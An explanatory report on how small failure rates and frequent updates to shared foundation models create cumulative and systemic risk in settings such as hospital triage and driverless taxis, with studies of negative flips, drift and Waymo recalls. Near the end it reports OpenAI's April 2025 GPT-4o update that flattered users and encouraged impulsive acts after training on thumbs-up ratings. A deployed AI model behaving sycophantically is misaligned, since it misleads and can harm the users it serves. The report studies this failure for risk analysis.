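# Cumulative and systemic risks from widely used, frequently updated AI models in critical systems

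## What cumulative and systemic risk mean

A foundation model is a large general-purpose AI model that serves as the base for many products. The company that trains one and offers it to others is its provider. Organisations that use the model in their own products or operations, such as banks, hospitals, software firms and public offices, are deployers. Few deployers train a model from scratch, because renting or downloading an existing one costs far less, so organisations with no dealings with one another depend on the same model. Providers change the model often, and many deployers adapt it further.

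This arrangement creates two kinds of risk. Cumulative risk is risk that grows because small chances of harm recur over many uses, deployers and changes to the model. Systemic risk is the risk that many parts of a system fail together, causing the function they jointly serve to fail. Testing a model by itself reveals little about either risk. Neumann and Singh (2026) observe in *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects* that many safety evaluations test models this way.

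Nearly half of China's leading hospitals adopted one family of AI models within five months in 2025. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, had released a capable model that anyone could download and use commercially for free. Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Promoting Responsible DeepSeek Deployment in Health Care*, searched the public announcements of China's 100 top-ranked hospitals and by late June had found 58 deployments in 48 of them, most commonly to help with diagnosis. Only 21 of the 58 announcements clearly mentioned an assessment before deployment, though some hospitals may have tested more than they disclosed. Thirty-two did not give the model's version, so an outsider could not work out from the announcements which hospitals ran the same one.

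### From the provider to a decision about a patient

In an emergency department, a triage nurse sorts patients by urgency. The nurse asks what is wrong, takes vital signs and assigns a level, often on the Emergency Severity Index, which runs from 1 (needs life-saving treatment now) to 5 (can safely wait). Suppose a hospital adopts a tool, based on a foundation model, that processes the nurse's conversation with the patient and suggests a level to the nurse.

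The tool's behaviour depends first on the model's weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts and that the model uses to turn an input into an output. If the model runs on the provider's machines, the provider can replace the weights with a new version. A hospital that downloads the weights keeps them until it installs others. Even then, hospitals using "the same model" may have different weights. Lv, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Development and Deployment of DeepSeek‐Based Applications in Healthcare*, found hospitals running DeepSeek-R1 in sizes from 32 billion to 671 billion weights. The smaller versions are distilled, which means they are separate models trained to imitate the large one.

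Next, the hospital may fine-tune the model, which means training it further on a smaller set of examples, such as its own past triage records. *Locally Deployable Small Language Models for Emergency Department Decision Support* (2026) compares ways of doing this with open models small enough to run inside a hospital. Full fine-tuning adjusts all the weights, while lighter methods keep them fixed and train a small addition to the model. If the provider hosts the model, the provider and the hospital both shape the fine-tuned version. *The Economics of AI Supply Chain Regulation* (2026) describes the provider contributing the base model and computing infrastructure, and the deployer, here the hospital, contributing data and expertise.

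A model's weights produce answers only when run by serving software, which queues requests, spreads them over many machines and stores intermediate results for reuse. In August and early September 2025, three faults in this software intermittently worsened the answers of Claude, Anthropic's model family. According to Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues*, the early complaints were hard to distinguish from the usual variation in user feedback.

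The provider or the deployer can also place instructions ahead of every conversation. The hospital might instruct the model to choose the more urgent level when in doubt. On 16 April 2026 Anthropic added an instruction to its programming tool, Claude Code, to make answers less wordy. Together with other changes to the instructions, it lowered the quality of the code, and the company withdrew it four days later. Some weeks earlier Anthropic had also reduced the tool's default "reasoning effort", roughly the amount of computation the model uses before it answers. Neither change altered the weights. The Decoder's *Anthropic confirms Claude Code problems and promises stricter quality controls* adds that the API, the interface through which a deployer's own software calls the model, was unaffected. So two customers using the same model from the same provider could have had quite different experiences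 that month.

Safety filters are checks, separate from the model, that block or alter its inputs or outputs. They can fail in settings their designers did not anticipate. For example, a filter meant to block discussion of overdoses could hide a patient's overdose from the triage staff who need to know about it.

The proposed level then reaches the nurse, who accepts or overrides it. The quality of the proposal depends a good deal on when in the triage process the hospital uses the tool. Kanhere and Narasimhan (2026), in *LLMs Anchor on Chief Complaint and Fail to Integrate Evidence in Sequential Clinical Triage*, tested six language models on completed records and on triage conversations still in progress. Every model did markedly worse on the unfinished conversations. On a scale of agreement where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance, three expert clinicians scored between 0.887 and 0.929, and the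 best model scored 0.295. A hospital that read only the results for completed records would therefore greatly overestimate how well the tool works during a triage conversation.

Control over the chain depends on who runs the model:

| What can change | Provider hosts the model | Hospital runs its own copy |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Provider | Hospital, by installing another version |
| Fine-tuning | Hospital, often with the provider's tools | Hospital or its software supplier |
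| Serving software | Provider or its cloud host | Hospital or its software supplier |
| Instructions | Provider and hospital, each for its own layer | Hospital or its software supplier |
| Safety filters | Provider; the hospital can add more | Hospital or its software supplier |

An update is any change to a model in service, including every change in the table, with or without a new version number. No single party sees all of these changes. According to Neumann and Singh, each party typically sees and controls only the components it manages.

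*AI Supply Chains* (Hopkins, Cen and colleagues, 2025) defines this loss of control formally. It represents the chain as a directed graph, with a node for each model or dataset and an arrow from each component to whatever uses it. Control is dispersed at a node when an upstream change alters the node's behaviour and its owner cannot restore the old behaviour by changing its own component. If new weights lead the tool to rate chest pain in young women as less urgent, the hospital may be unable to restore the tool's earlier behaviour, even by rewriting its instructions and fine-tuning again. It could move to another provider, but *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (2025) warns that switching may be costly once an application depends on one model's quirks.

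### Small harms and joint failures

A risk can be cumulative without being systemic. For example, if 200 hospitals use the triage tool, it might rate a patient too low about once a week in each of them without the nurse catching it. The cases are unrelated, with one patient having a stroke and another early sepsis. After a year, more than 10,000 patients have waited too long, but emergency care has not broken down anywhere on any day.

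Now suppose the tool has made no mistakes until its first Monday in service, when an update makes it give every patient the middle level. All 200 triage desks stop sorting patients within the same hour. A single overwhelmed hospital could send ambulances to its neighbours, but here the neighbours have the same problem, so emergency care fails across the region even though no earlier errors had accumulated.

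Averages capture harm that builds up gradually but can miss harm that happens all at once. Ashour and El-Banna (2026), in *Technological Integration in Triage With AI and Machine Learning*, reviewed 27 studies and projected that AI-assisted triage might lead to 12 to 38 fewer missed critical illnesses per 10,000 emergency visits, but 45 to 120 more unnecessary escalations. These are scenarios under stated assumptions, and the review concludes that good discrimination in studies does not make the tools ready for clinical use. Even if the projections were accurate, 100 unnecessary escalations would give the same average whether they were spread over months or happened in one night, though they would overwhelm a department only if they happened in one night.

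Human staff also make triage errors. *Locally Deployable Small Language Models* cites a review of triage in the field, which found that staff rated 14–34% of patients too low and 12–31% too high. A tool can therefore harm many people in total and still harm fewer than the practice it replaces, so any estimate of cumulative risk should include that comparison. Human staff have an advantage on systemic risk that accuracy figures don't capture, because 200 nurses do not all start making the same mistake at once, as a widely used tool can after an update.

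A single highly capable system can be dangerous because someone misuses it or because it pursues goals its makers did not intend. Systemic risk, by contrast, comes from interactions and can arise even when every model works exactly as designed. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) makes this point and also distinguishes between "decisive" and "accumulative" routes to failure.

### The term's origin in finance

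Economists used the term "systemic risk" long before anyone applied it to AI. Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk*, trace its rise from the Great Depression, when local bank failures set off further failures across the financial system. The term entered policy in 1990 with the Lamfalussy Report, in which a committee of central banks examined how banks offset their debts to one another. In 2003 George Kaufman and Kenneth Scott gave one of the most cited definitions: the risk of "breakdowns in an entire system, as opposed to breakdowns in individual parts". In 2008 Steven Schwarcz shifted the emphasis to the chain of losses that one event sets off. Schwarcz calls those losses "cumulative", which can confuse readers with a background in AI, because the losses all follow from a single event, whereas the 10,000 triage errors above have no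 common cause.

The financial crisis made systemic risk a practical matter for governments. At the G20's request, the International Monetary Fund, the Bank for International Settlements and the Financial Stability Board produced *Guidance to Assess the Systemic Importance of Financial Institutions, Markets and Instruments* (2009). It defines a systemic event as a disruption to the flow of financial services that stems from trouble in the financial system and could seriously damage the wider economy. Under this definition, a fall in share prices that leaves millions of people poorer is not systemic unless a service such as lending suffers. The guidance also warns that small institutions can matter collectively if they get into distress at the same time. Two hundred hospitals using the same triage tool are in a similar position.

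The analogy is imperfect. Trouble at a bank spreads largely through debts and contracts, which leave records, while a faulty model can reach all its deployers at once even if they have no dealings with each other. Hacker and colleagues also regard AI systems as more opaque than financial markets and more prone to feedback. They criticize the EU's AI Act for limiting its legal definition of systemic risk to risks specific to the most advanced models.

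### Four levels of systemic risk

Hacker and colleagues sort AI's systemic risks by where the failure arises. At the simplest level, it arises in a single model that many organisations depend on. This is a form of monoculture, in which many decision-makers rely on the same model or on models that behave alike. If a leading language model is biased, the same bias can distort hiring, lending and content moderation.

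Several models can also fail together because their makers used similar data or designs. Financial institutions that use such models may all react the same way in a period of stress, making market swings larger.

The third level is a model within a platform that spreads its output. For example, Grok, the chatbot on the social network X, produced large numbers of intimate images of people without their consent. The last level is a model within an institution, such as a predictive policing system that entrenches old biases by carrying them into decisions about where to send officers.

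One tool can belong to more than one level. The triage model is a single point of failure for the hospitals that share it, and it is also part of an institution whose staffing and routines adjust to it. The scheme therefore helps to locate a fault but does not settle whether a given harm is systemic. To decide that, the three authors look at scale, collective harm beyond the sum of individual harms, irreversibility and complexity. By these criteria they count AI's energy use as systemic, and in general its false statements too. This definition covers more than the joint failure of a function. In the sense used here, a million unrelated false statements would be a cumulative harm unless they eroded something people rely on in common, such as trust in court evidence. Hacker and colleagues think that erosion is a real prospect, and much of the disagreement over the word "systemic" is about whether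 such trust counts as a function that can fail.

### Which systems are critical

A critical system is one whose failure would endanger lives or interrupt a service that people cannot do without for long. Recital 110 of the AI Act, which *A Taxonomy of Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (2024) quotes, mentions major accidents, disruptions of critical sectors and serious consequences for public health and safety. *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (2024) describes critical sectors as digital or other critical infrastructure.

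A list of sectors is too coarse, however, because one hospital may use AI for both trivial and vital work. Judging each use by the criteria that the IMF, BIS and FSB proposed for finance works better. These criteria are the size of the service, how easily it can be replaced, and how many other activities are linked to it.

*Implementation of large language models in electronic health records* (Yuksel, 2025) describes a European university hospital that added an open model to its patient record system. In five months, 1,028 users held 14,910 conversations with it. That is sizeable use, but the users mostly wanted information or help with documents, and a doctor who loses the assistant for an afternoon can still read the record directly.

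Substitution is harder on a telephone triage line. *Duke Cancer Institute to roll out AI agent to nurse triage line* (Hughes, 2026) reports that a pilot of an AI voice agent at the North Carolina institute cut the share of calls going directly to triage nurses by nearly two-thirds. (An agent is an AI system that takes actions rather than only giving answers.) The institute is now extending the agent to all eight of its locations. If they see the same reduction and the agent then fails, nurses at every location will simultaneously face almost three times as many direct calls as before the failure. The severity would depend on the fallback, meaning a tested way to keep the service running without the AI model, and on conditions at the time. The 2009 guidance treats systemic importance as a matter of degree that shifts with conditions, and nurses who could cover the triage line by hand in a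 quiet week may be unable to do so during a winter flu outbreak.

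## How small failure rates add up over many uses and many updates

A failure rate that looks negligible for one decision can make failure close to certain for a service that makes millions of them. Suppose that each decision fails with probability p, independently of the others. One decision succeeds with probability 1 − p, two in a row succeed with probability (1 − p)², and n in a row with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The chance of at least one failure is therefore

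1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

The expected number of failures, meaning the average over many repetitions, is np.

A service that makes a million decisions a day and fails once in a million has an average of one failure a day. The chance of at least one failure on any given day is about 63%, because some days have more than one. Over a week, the chance rises to 99.9%. For n independent decisions that each fail with probability p, the chance of at least one failure is 1 − (1 − p)^n. When p is small, this is very close to 1 − e^(−np), so it depends almost entirely on the product np. If a provider makes its model ten times more reliable while use grows tenfold, the expected number of failures stays the same.

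The expected number of failures is the better guide when each failure harms one person, as a triage error does, but the chance of at least one failure matters more when a single failure would be a disaster.

### Updates as repeated trials

The same formula works for updates. If each update has a 2% chance of introducing a serious fault, the chance of at least one in 24 updates is 38%. Most products also have several parts that change separately, such as the triage tool's weights, instructions, filters and serving software. A product with ten parts, each updated monthly, goes through 120 updates a year. At 2% each, the chance of at least one serious fault in the year is 91%, and the expected number is 2.4.

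The 2% is an assumption for illustration, and the answer is sensitive to it. With a 0.2% chance per update, 120 updates give 21%.

### When failures are not independent

The expected number of failures, np, is correct even when failures depend on one another, but the formula for the chance of at least one failure requires independent trials. Suppose the service above has a fault in its serving software that ruins answers in blocks of 100. The average could still be one failure a day, but with 100 failures on roughly one day in a hundred and none on the other 99. The chance of any failure on a given day would fall from 63% to about 1%, but a bad day would be much worse. The extreme case is a common shock, in which one fault affects every user at the same time.

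If each of n updates has a probability p of failure, the chance of at least one failure is between p and np, whether or not the failures are independent. For the 24 updates, each with a 2% chance of failure, the range is 2% to 48%.

Faults in one provider's updates are unlikely to be independent, since the same people and the same tests check each update. If half of all providers never ship a serious fault and the other half ship one in 4% of updates, the average is still 2%. But a deployer who picks a provider at random then faces a 31% chance of at least one fault over 24 updates, instead of the 38% it would face if every provider had a 2% rate. A deployer who has already seen one fault should expect more, because the provider must belong to the half that ships them. A fault can also make later ones less likely, if it leads engineers to test the next few updates more thoroughly.

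### What a clean test record can show

So far we have treated p as known, but in practice someone has to estimate it, often from tests with no failures. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of n trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. The usual 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance drops to 5%. At any higher rate, a test with no failures would be even less likely. Solving (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 gives p ≈ 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

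If a triage tool handles 3,000 test cases without a dangerous error, its rate of such errors is, with 95% confidence, at most one in 1,000. The true rate may be far lower, but 3,000 cases are too few to establish that. A single failure in the same test would raise the upper bound to about 4.7 in 3,000, or 1.6 in 1,000.

The table gives the time a service needs to collect enough clean decisions at two volumes of use.

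| Highest failure rate to be ruled in | Clean decisions needed | At 10,000 a day | At 1 million a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 7 hours | 4 minutes |
| 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 30 days | 7 hours |
| 1 in 1 million | 3 million | 300 days | 3 days |
| 1 in 100 million | 300 million | 82 years | 300 days |

If the provider replaces the model every month and the count restarts each time, the smaller service can never support a claim of a failure rate lower than one in 100,000. The larger one can support a claim of one in a million, but not one in 100 million. These times are optimistic, because a record without failures is evidence only if someone would have noticed a failure. A hospital may learn days later that a patient sent to the waiting room had a stroke, and it may never learn of some cases.

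Whether the count must start again depends on what changed. New weights can change the answer to any input, so the old record alone is weak evidence of how the updated model will perform. If an update only moves the model to faster machines, more of the old record still applies, although the serving faults at Anthropic in 2025 are a reason not to assume that such changes are harmless.

A deployer can check whether an update has raised the failure rate by running the old and new versions on the same stored cases. If they reach different decisions in a fraction d of cases, the new version's failure rate can exceed the old one's by at most d. This takes much less work than a fresh test because nobody needs to know the right answers. The disagreements will include any negative flips, which are cases that the old version got right and the new one gets wrong. But the rule of three also applies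 to d, so 300,000 cases without a disagreement show only that d is probably below one in 100,000. The stored cases must also resemble future ones, and the method works poorly for agents because an agent's actions change what it encounters next.

### Forecasting failures too rare to appear in a test

A test can provide more information if it records how close each case came to failure. Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so a model that refuses a dangerous request once may comply on the five-hundredth attempt. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) use a small test to forecast what will happen in a much larger deployment. They base the forecast on each query's elicitation probability, which is the probability that the query produces the unwanted behaviour.

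The researchers first estimate the elicitation probability p of each test query and convert it to a score, −log(−log p), which rises with p. They take the ten highest scores and, for each, find the fraction of test queries that score at least as high. Extreme-value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima, suggests that the logarithm of this fraction should fall roughly in a straight line as the score rises. Extending the line to a fraction of one in 100,000 gives the elicitation probability to expect from the worst of 100,000 queries. They calculate the chance of at least one failure in the whole deployment using the earlier formula with unequal probabilities: 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ).

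They tested this on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, using 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast results for up to 90,000. The forecast for the worst query came within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. It was too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores. Forecasts of the chance of at least one harmful output, made from 1,000 test queries, missed by 1.3 orders of magnitude on average, or about twentyfold. That is accurate enough to distinguish a serious risk from a remote one, but not to certify a rate. The experiments also showed that the total risk can be high even when no single query is likely to succeed, as the basic formula implies.

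Most of these tests measured the probability of one particular harmful sentence, which is easier to compute than the probability of any useful harmful answer. A smaller experiment sampled full answers. In 75% of its cases, the forecasts correctly predicted whether the worst query would succeed more than half the time.

The larger problem is that the study's conditions differ from real use. Jones and colleagues studied deployments at most 1,000 times larger than the tests, while popular models handle billions of queries a day. They also drew test and deployment queries from the same source, but real attackers adapt and ordinary users find new uses for a model. An update can change every elicitation probability, so a provider would have to repeat the forecast for each version. It is at least feasible to do that within a month, while it often isn't feasible to collect hundreds of millions of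 clean decisions in that time.

### Waymo's record on the road

Waymo, the driverless taxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, has an unusually long public record for testing these ideas because American regulators require it to report crashes. It develops the driving software and runs the cars, so it is both provider and deployer, and a single release can reach the entire fleet.

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. According to Waymo's own analysis, they had 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas, with 0.67 per million miles compared with 3.77. That is about 180 crashes instead of more than 1,000, which is plenty for a statistical comparison. *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people*, from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), offers some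 outside support. It examined about 50 million driverless miles and found 68% fewer crashes serious enough to report to the police, according to Benzinga's *Waymo Robotaxis Crashed 68% Less Than Human Drivers in Three Major Cities* (2026), though Waymo did worse than human drivers in Austin.

Deaths are much rarer, so there is less evidence about them. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Kalra and Paddock of the research organisation RAND calculated that driverless cars would have to travel 275 million miles without a death to demonstrate a fatality rate no higher than that of American drivers, which was then 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. This distance follows from the rule of three. A test fleet of 100 cars driving continuously would have needed 12.5 years to cover it. Waymo has driven almost that far, but the figure applies only to a fleet with no deaths. Waymo does not report fatal crashes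 separately because, it says, it has driven too few miles for a statistically significant result.

More miles are needed once deaths occur. Kalra and Paddock estimate that it would take 8.8 billion miles to measure the fatality rate to within 20%, and 11 billion to have an 80% chance of showing that a fleet is 20% safer than human drivers. *Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) objects that such estimates rely on the bell curve, which is inaccurate when crashes are few. This matters little for a 20% improvement, where the calculation involves dozens of deaths, but it does matter for a large one. For a fleet 80% safer than human drivers, RAND's formula gives about 180 million miles, which can't be right because even a fleet without a single death would need more. An exact calculation gives about 580 million. If Waymo's cars are that much safer, the company needs roughly twice its present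 mileage to show it.

By then the software will have changed many times. Waymo pools crashes from all its releases, arguing that recent miles carry the most weight and that splitting the data would weaken the comparison. The pooled data are a reasonable basis for judging how the service has affected road safety so far, but they are much weaker evidence about the next release, which Waymo assesses separately before release.

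Updating one component of a system can make the safety record of another out of date. American drivers must stop for a school bus that has its red lights flashing. Waymo's software had a feature to keep its cars from blocking buses and other priority vehicles, and for some time it caused no known violations of this rule. A release dated 20 August 2025 left the feature unchanged but altered a component that its safety depended on, which predicted what other road users would do. After that, some cars stopped for a school bus but then drove on while children might be crossing, because the software misclassified the cars as blocking the bus. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which Waymo filed with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), attributes 12 citations and no collisions to the fault.

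The headline crash figures also leave out freeways, where Waymo has driven too few miles for a comparison. On 11 November 2026, California barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways after several had entered construction zones. Waymo then stopped freeway rides in every market, the second such interruption of the year (Potter, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*). On 19 November, Waymo filed two recalls, one for closed freeway lanes and one for intersections where police direct traffic by hand. A recall here is a formal notice of a defect and does not require the cars to go to a garage. Each recall apparently covered the whole fleet of 4,488 vehicles (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). Eleven closed-lane incidents had occurred since the start of October, but none involved a collision, so a crash rate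 would not have included them.

### One update can also repair a whole fleet

Shared software spreads repairs as readily as faults, so a fleet can be corrected faster than the habits of thousands of human drivers. After Waymo decided on 30 October 2025 to correct the school-bus fault, it took 18 days to update all 3,067 affected vehicles. It responded faster to flooding. On 20 April 2026, an empty car came upon an impassable flooded road, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026*. By the end of that day, Waymo had given every affected vehicle new maps and tighter limits on driving in bad weather, according to NHTSA's recall notice, although a permanent remedy was still in development.

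An update that reaches every car may still not fix the problem. Waymo updated its software in June 2026 to keep cars out of freeway construction zones and resumed freeway driving on 25 June, according to the recall notice *Software may allow vehicle to enter and drive in freeway construction zones* (2026). The autumn incidents happened after that update. NHTSA is investigating whether the school-bus update worked, because most of the violations happened after Waymo deployed it, as Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports.

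Even so, avoiding updates would leave known faults in service. Suppose a model makes 100 errors a day and an update would halve that number, but carries a 2% chance of a fault that causes 1,000 extra errors before the provider withdraws it. On average, that risk adds 20 errors, and the improvement prevents that many in less than half a day. If the provider notices the fault only after 10,000 extra errors, the average rises to 200, which takes four days to offset. The update is worth making on average in both cases, but in the second it carries a 2% chance of causing 10,000 extra errors.

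## How an update changes the behaviour that other systems rely on

Total error counts do not show which cases an update changed. Suppose a new version of the triage tool raises its accuracy from 90% to 93%. It might correct 3% of cases and leave the rest unchanged, or it might correct 10% and introduce errors in another 7%. The second update would cause 70,000 new errors per million patients, all in cases that the old version got right, where staff have no reason to look for them.

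The negative flip rate measures this loss as a share of the cases that the old version got right:

negative flip rate = Pr(new wrong | old right)

If the rate is 4% in the example, then out of a million cases, the update introduces errors in 36,000 of the 900,000 that the old version got right. To reach 93% accuracy, it must also fix 66,000 of the old version's 100,000 errors. The new version then makes 70,000 errors, more than half of which the old version did not make.

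### Why an improvement can leave a deployer worse off

A deployer's cases may differ from those in the provider's tests. If one kind of case makes up a tenth of the tests, an update could lower accuracy on it from 90% to 80% while raising overall accuracy to 93%. In a hospital where half the cases are of that kind, the tool's accuracy would fall to about 87%.

People and software also adapt to the old version. Nurses who have learned that the tool underrates abdominal pain in elderly patients check those cases themselves, but they have no such habit for the new version's mistakes. A program that reads the tool's answers may depend on their exact layout.

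The same update can help one deployer and hurt another that uses the model for the same job. Yu, Zuccon and Leelanupab (2026), in *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments*, had language models grade how relevant a passage is to a search query and compared the grades with human ones. They instructed the models either to give a grade directly or to check whether the passage answers a list of questions. When they replaced GPT-4o Mini with GPT-5 Mini, exact agreement with the human grades fell from 55.8% to 35.6% with direct grading and rose from 39.0% to 45.1% with the list of questions. Chance probably doesn't explain these changes, since repeated runs of Google's Gemini models on the same test varied by less than 0.1 percentage points.

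### Measuring change without the right answers

Counting negative flips requires the right answers, which a deployer often lacks. Abbas, Hassani and Awad (2026), in *RADE*, propose a simpler drift statistic that needs only the two versions' outcomes on the same requests:

drift = Pr(outcome differs between versions)

An outcome here is what the system does with a request, such as answering it, declining it, passing it to a person or authorising an action. For triage, the outcome could be the level the tool assigns, and drift would then be the same as the fraction d in the earlier check on stored cases.

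The drift statistic does not show whether a system got better or worse. In the example above, drift is at least 10.2%, because 3.6% of cases become wrong and 6.6% become right. If those two figures were swapped, drift would be just as high, but accuracy would fall by three points instead of rising. The statistic also misses changes within one type of outcome. A system that still answers a question about medication, but now names a different drug, shows no drift if the deployer records only that it answered. Abbas and colleagues therefore recommend scoring the answers for correctness as well.

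Randomness also makes an update's effect harder to measure, because the same version of a model can give different answers to the same question. Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023), in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, compared the March and June 2023 versions of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. On an opinion survey, about 27% of GPT-3.5's answers changed between versions, but two runs of the March version also differed on 2.8% of questions, and two runs of the June version on 7.0%. A deployer needs to know how much answers vary within a version before it can interpret a change between versions.

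Drift, the share of answers that change, is more informative alongside accuracy. On 340 questions from the American medical licensing exam, GPT-4's accuracy fell by 4.5 points, while 12.2% of its answers changed. These figures imply that between 4.5% and about 8.4% of the questions went from a correct answer to an incorrect one.

### Flips in updates to open models

Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, measured negative flips in real releases. They compared five pairs of successive versions from the Qwen, Llama, Mistral and Gemma families, all open models with 7 to 9 billion weights. A sixth pair, Llama 2 and Llama 3, was a boundary case because the newer model was so much stronger. The six benchmarks were two sets of multiple-choice questions (MMLU-Pro and GPQA), two of mathematics problems (GSM8K and the harder MATH) and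 two of programming tasks (HumanEval and MBPP). Average accuracy rose in every pair, but so did the number of lost answers, which the average concealed. The table gives the negative flip rates for the five main pairs.

| Update | Average accuracy gain | MMLU-Pro | GPQA | GSM8K | MATH | HumanEval | MBPP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 to 3 | 4 points | 29.3% | 41.5% | 2.6% | 5.2% | 12.0% | 13.5% |
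| Llama 3 to 3.1 | 6 points | 29.1% | 29.4% | 8.1% | 20.0% | 19.8% | 10.1% |
| Mistral v0.2 to v0.3 | 7 points | 28.3% | 30.2% | 23.6% | 55.2% | 23.3% | 14.0% |
| Qwen2 to 2.5 | 9 points | 27.4% | 44.9% | 4.2% | 6.1% | 10.4% | 11.7% |
| Gemma 1.1 to 2 | 20 points | 24.7% | 47.2% | 4.9% | 17.7% | 25.4% | 12.9% |

On MMLU-Pro, Qwen3 was 2.1 points more accurate than Qwen2.5, yet it lost 365 of the older model's 1,245 right answers. Some of these losses reflect guesswork. On GPQA, the models scored little better than the 25% expected by chance, so many of the old right answers were lucky guesses. On GSM8K, where Qwen2.5 solved about nine problems in ten, Qwen3 lost only 2.6% of the older model's right answers. The programming rates are based on few cases, with 10 to 17 flips per pair on HumanEval and 17 to 40 on MBPP. All the models were small and answered without a separate reasoning phase,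 so the rates for today's leading models could be quite different.

One known cause of flips is a shrinking margin, the gap between a model's score for the right answer and its highest score for a wrong one. According to *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training* (2025), teaching a classifier new categories tends to narrow the margins of the old ones, so a slight shift in the scores can then turn a right answer into a wrong one. Training can protect the old margins, but the model may then learn the new categories less well.

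Sheng and Lu also looked for a signal that deployers could use to identify which of the new version's answers to distrust. They started with the new version's confidence, the probability it assigns to its own answer, and tested whether other signals improved on it. Some of these used a single version, such as the gap between its top two options. Others compared the two versions, such as how much more probability the new version assigned to its own answer than the old version did. They scored each signal by the probability that it ranked a random flip above a random answer that stayed right, so a score of 0.5 is no better than chance.

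No signal worked in every case. Confidence scored 0.82 to 0.85 on MMLU-Pro, but only 0.42 on HumanEval for the Gemma update. Comparing versions helped most often with programming and the harder mathematics. A likely reason, though Sheng and Lu regard it as a hypothesis, is that confidence summarises a single multiple-choice answer well, whereas a program can look fluent throughout and fail because of one line.

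Even the good scores overstate how well the method works, because they cover only the cases that the old version got right, and a deployer usually can't identify those. Without that knowledge, confidence scored only 0.59 to 0.63 on MMLU-Pro. The researchers also tried sending the riskiest tenth of requests back to the old version. For the Gemma update on HumanEval, choosing those requests by comparing the two versions caught 5 of 17 flips and raised accuracy by 1.8 points, or about three problems out of 164. Similar signals produced no net gain in the other two trials, and the researchers chose all the signals after seeing the results.

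### Requirements that nobody wrote down

Deployers rarely state everything they want from a model, and updates are particularly likely to change how it handles the requirements they leave out. In *What Prompts Don't Say*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025) drew up 20 requirements for each of three tasks: explaining code, advising travellers and describing products. Each prompt stated ten of the 20, and the researchers automatically checked the outputs against all of them. In 41.1% of cases, the models met an unstated requirement at least 98% of the time.

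The researchers then compared three versions of GPT-4o and three of Llama 3. Performance on a requirement got worse in 22.9% of cases. It fell by more than 20% on 5.9% of the unstated requirements, almost twice the share for stated ones. The August 2024 version of GPT-4o was 48% less likely than the May version to produce answers that a reader could skim and 14% less likely to mention customer support. A deployer who had never thought to test for such changes could easily overlook them.

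Writing every requirement into the prompt is only a partial remedy. As Yang and colleagues added requirements, the models followed each one less reliably, and performance fell by as much as 19%.

### Better code that stopped running

The 2023 study of GPT-4 found an early and much-discussed case of an update breaking other software. Chen and colleagues gave the model 50 easy problems from LeetCode, a site for practising programming, and submitted its answers unedited to the site's automatic judge. The March version passed 52% of the time and the June version 10%. Journalists asked in headlines whether ChatGPT was getting dumber, but Zou told Scientific American, for its article *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time*, that it was very difficult to say in general whether the models were improving or declining.

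The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor replied in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* that the study had measured a change in behaviour, not a loss of capability. The June version put its code between rows of punctuation marks that chat windows use to format code. The judge could not run code with those marks in place, so fewer of the June programs ran. A later edition of the study removed the extra text and tested the programs again. In that test, GPT-4's pass rate was 52% for the March version and 70% for the June version.

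Narayanan and Kapoor made a similar objection to a reported decline in arithmetic. The first edition had tested GPT-4's ability to identify prime numbers using only primes, so a model that switched from usually answering "prime" to usually answering "not prime" would appear to have become much worse at the task. This objection is weaker, because the later edition used equal numbers of primes and non-primes and accuracy still fell from 84% to 51%. Narayanan and Kapoor probably got a different result because they had tested non-primes without small factors, which are harder to recognise.

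Whether behaviour or capability changed makes little difference to a deployer whose software runs the code as it arrives, as Narayanan and Kapoor themselves say. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026), which proposes compatibility gates that block an update until it passes the deployer's own tests, describes the fall to 10% as happening without any version change. That is mistaken, because the March and June versions had separate names and customers could choose between them.

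### Faults that the providers' own tests missed

OpenAI gave its customers no such choice when it updated GPT-4o in ChatGPT on 24 and 25 April 2025. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered users, endorsed their doubts and encouraged anger and impulsive acts. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone. One of them added a reward signal to training based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believes the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

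OpenAI's tests before launch gave mostly good results, but none of them measured sycophancy. In a small trial, users seemed to like the new version. Such trials count thumbs-up ratings, among other things, so this one partly measured what training had just optimised. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI released it because of the test and trial results.

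By Sunday 27 April the problem was clear. OpenAI changed the model's instructions that night to limit the effects and began restoring the previous version on Monday. The rollback took about 24 hours. OpenAI had not announced the update in advance because it expected the change to be subtle. It concluded that there is "no such thing as a 'small' launch" and promised to treat behaviour problems as grounds for blocking a launch.

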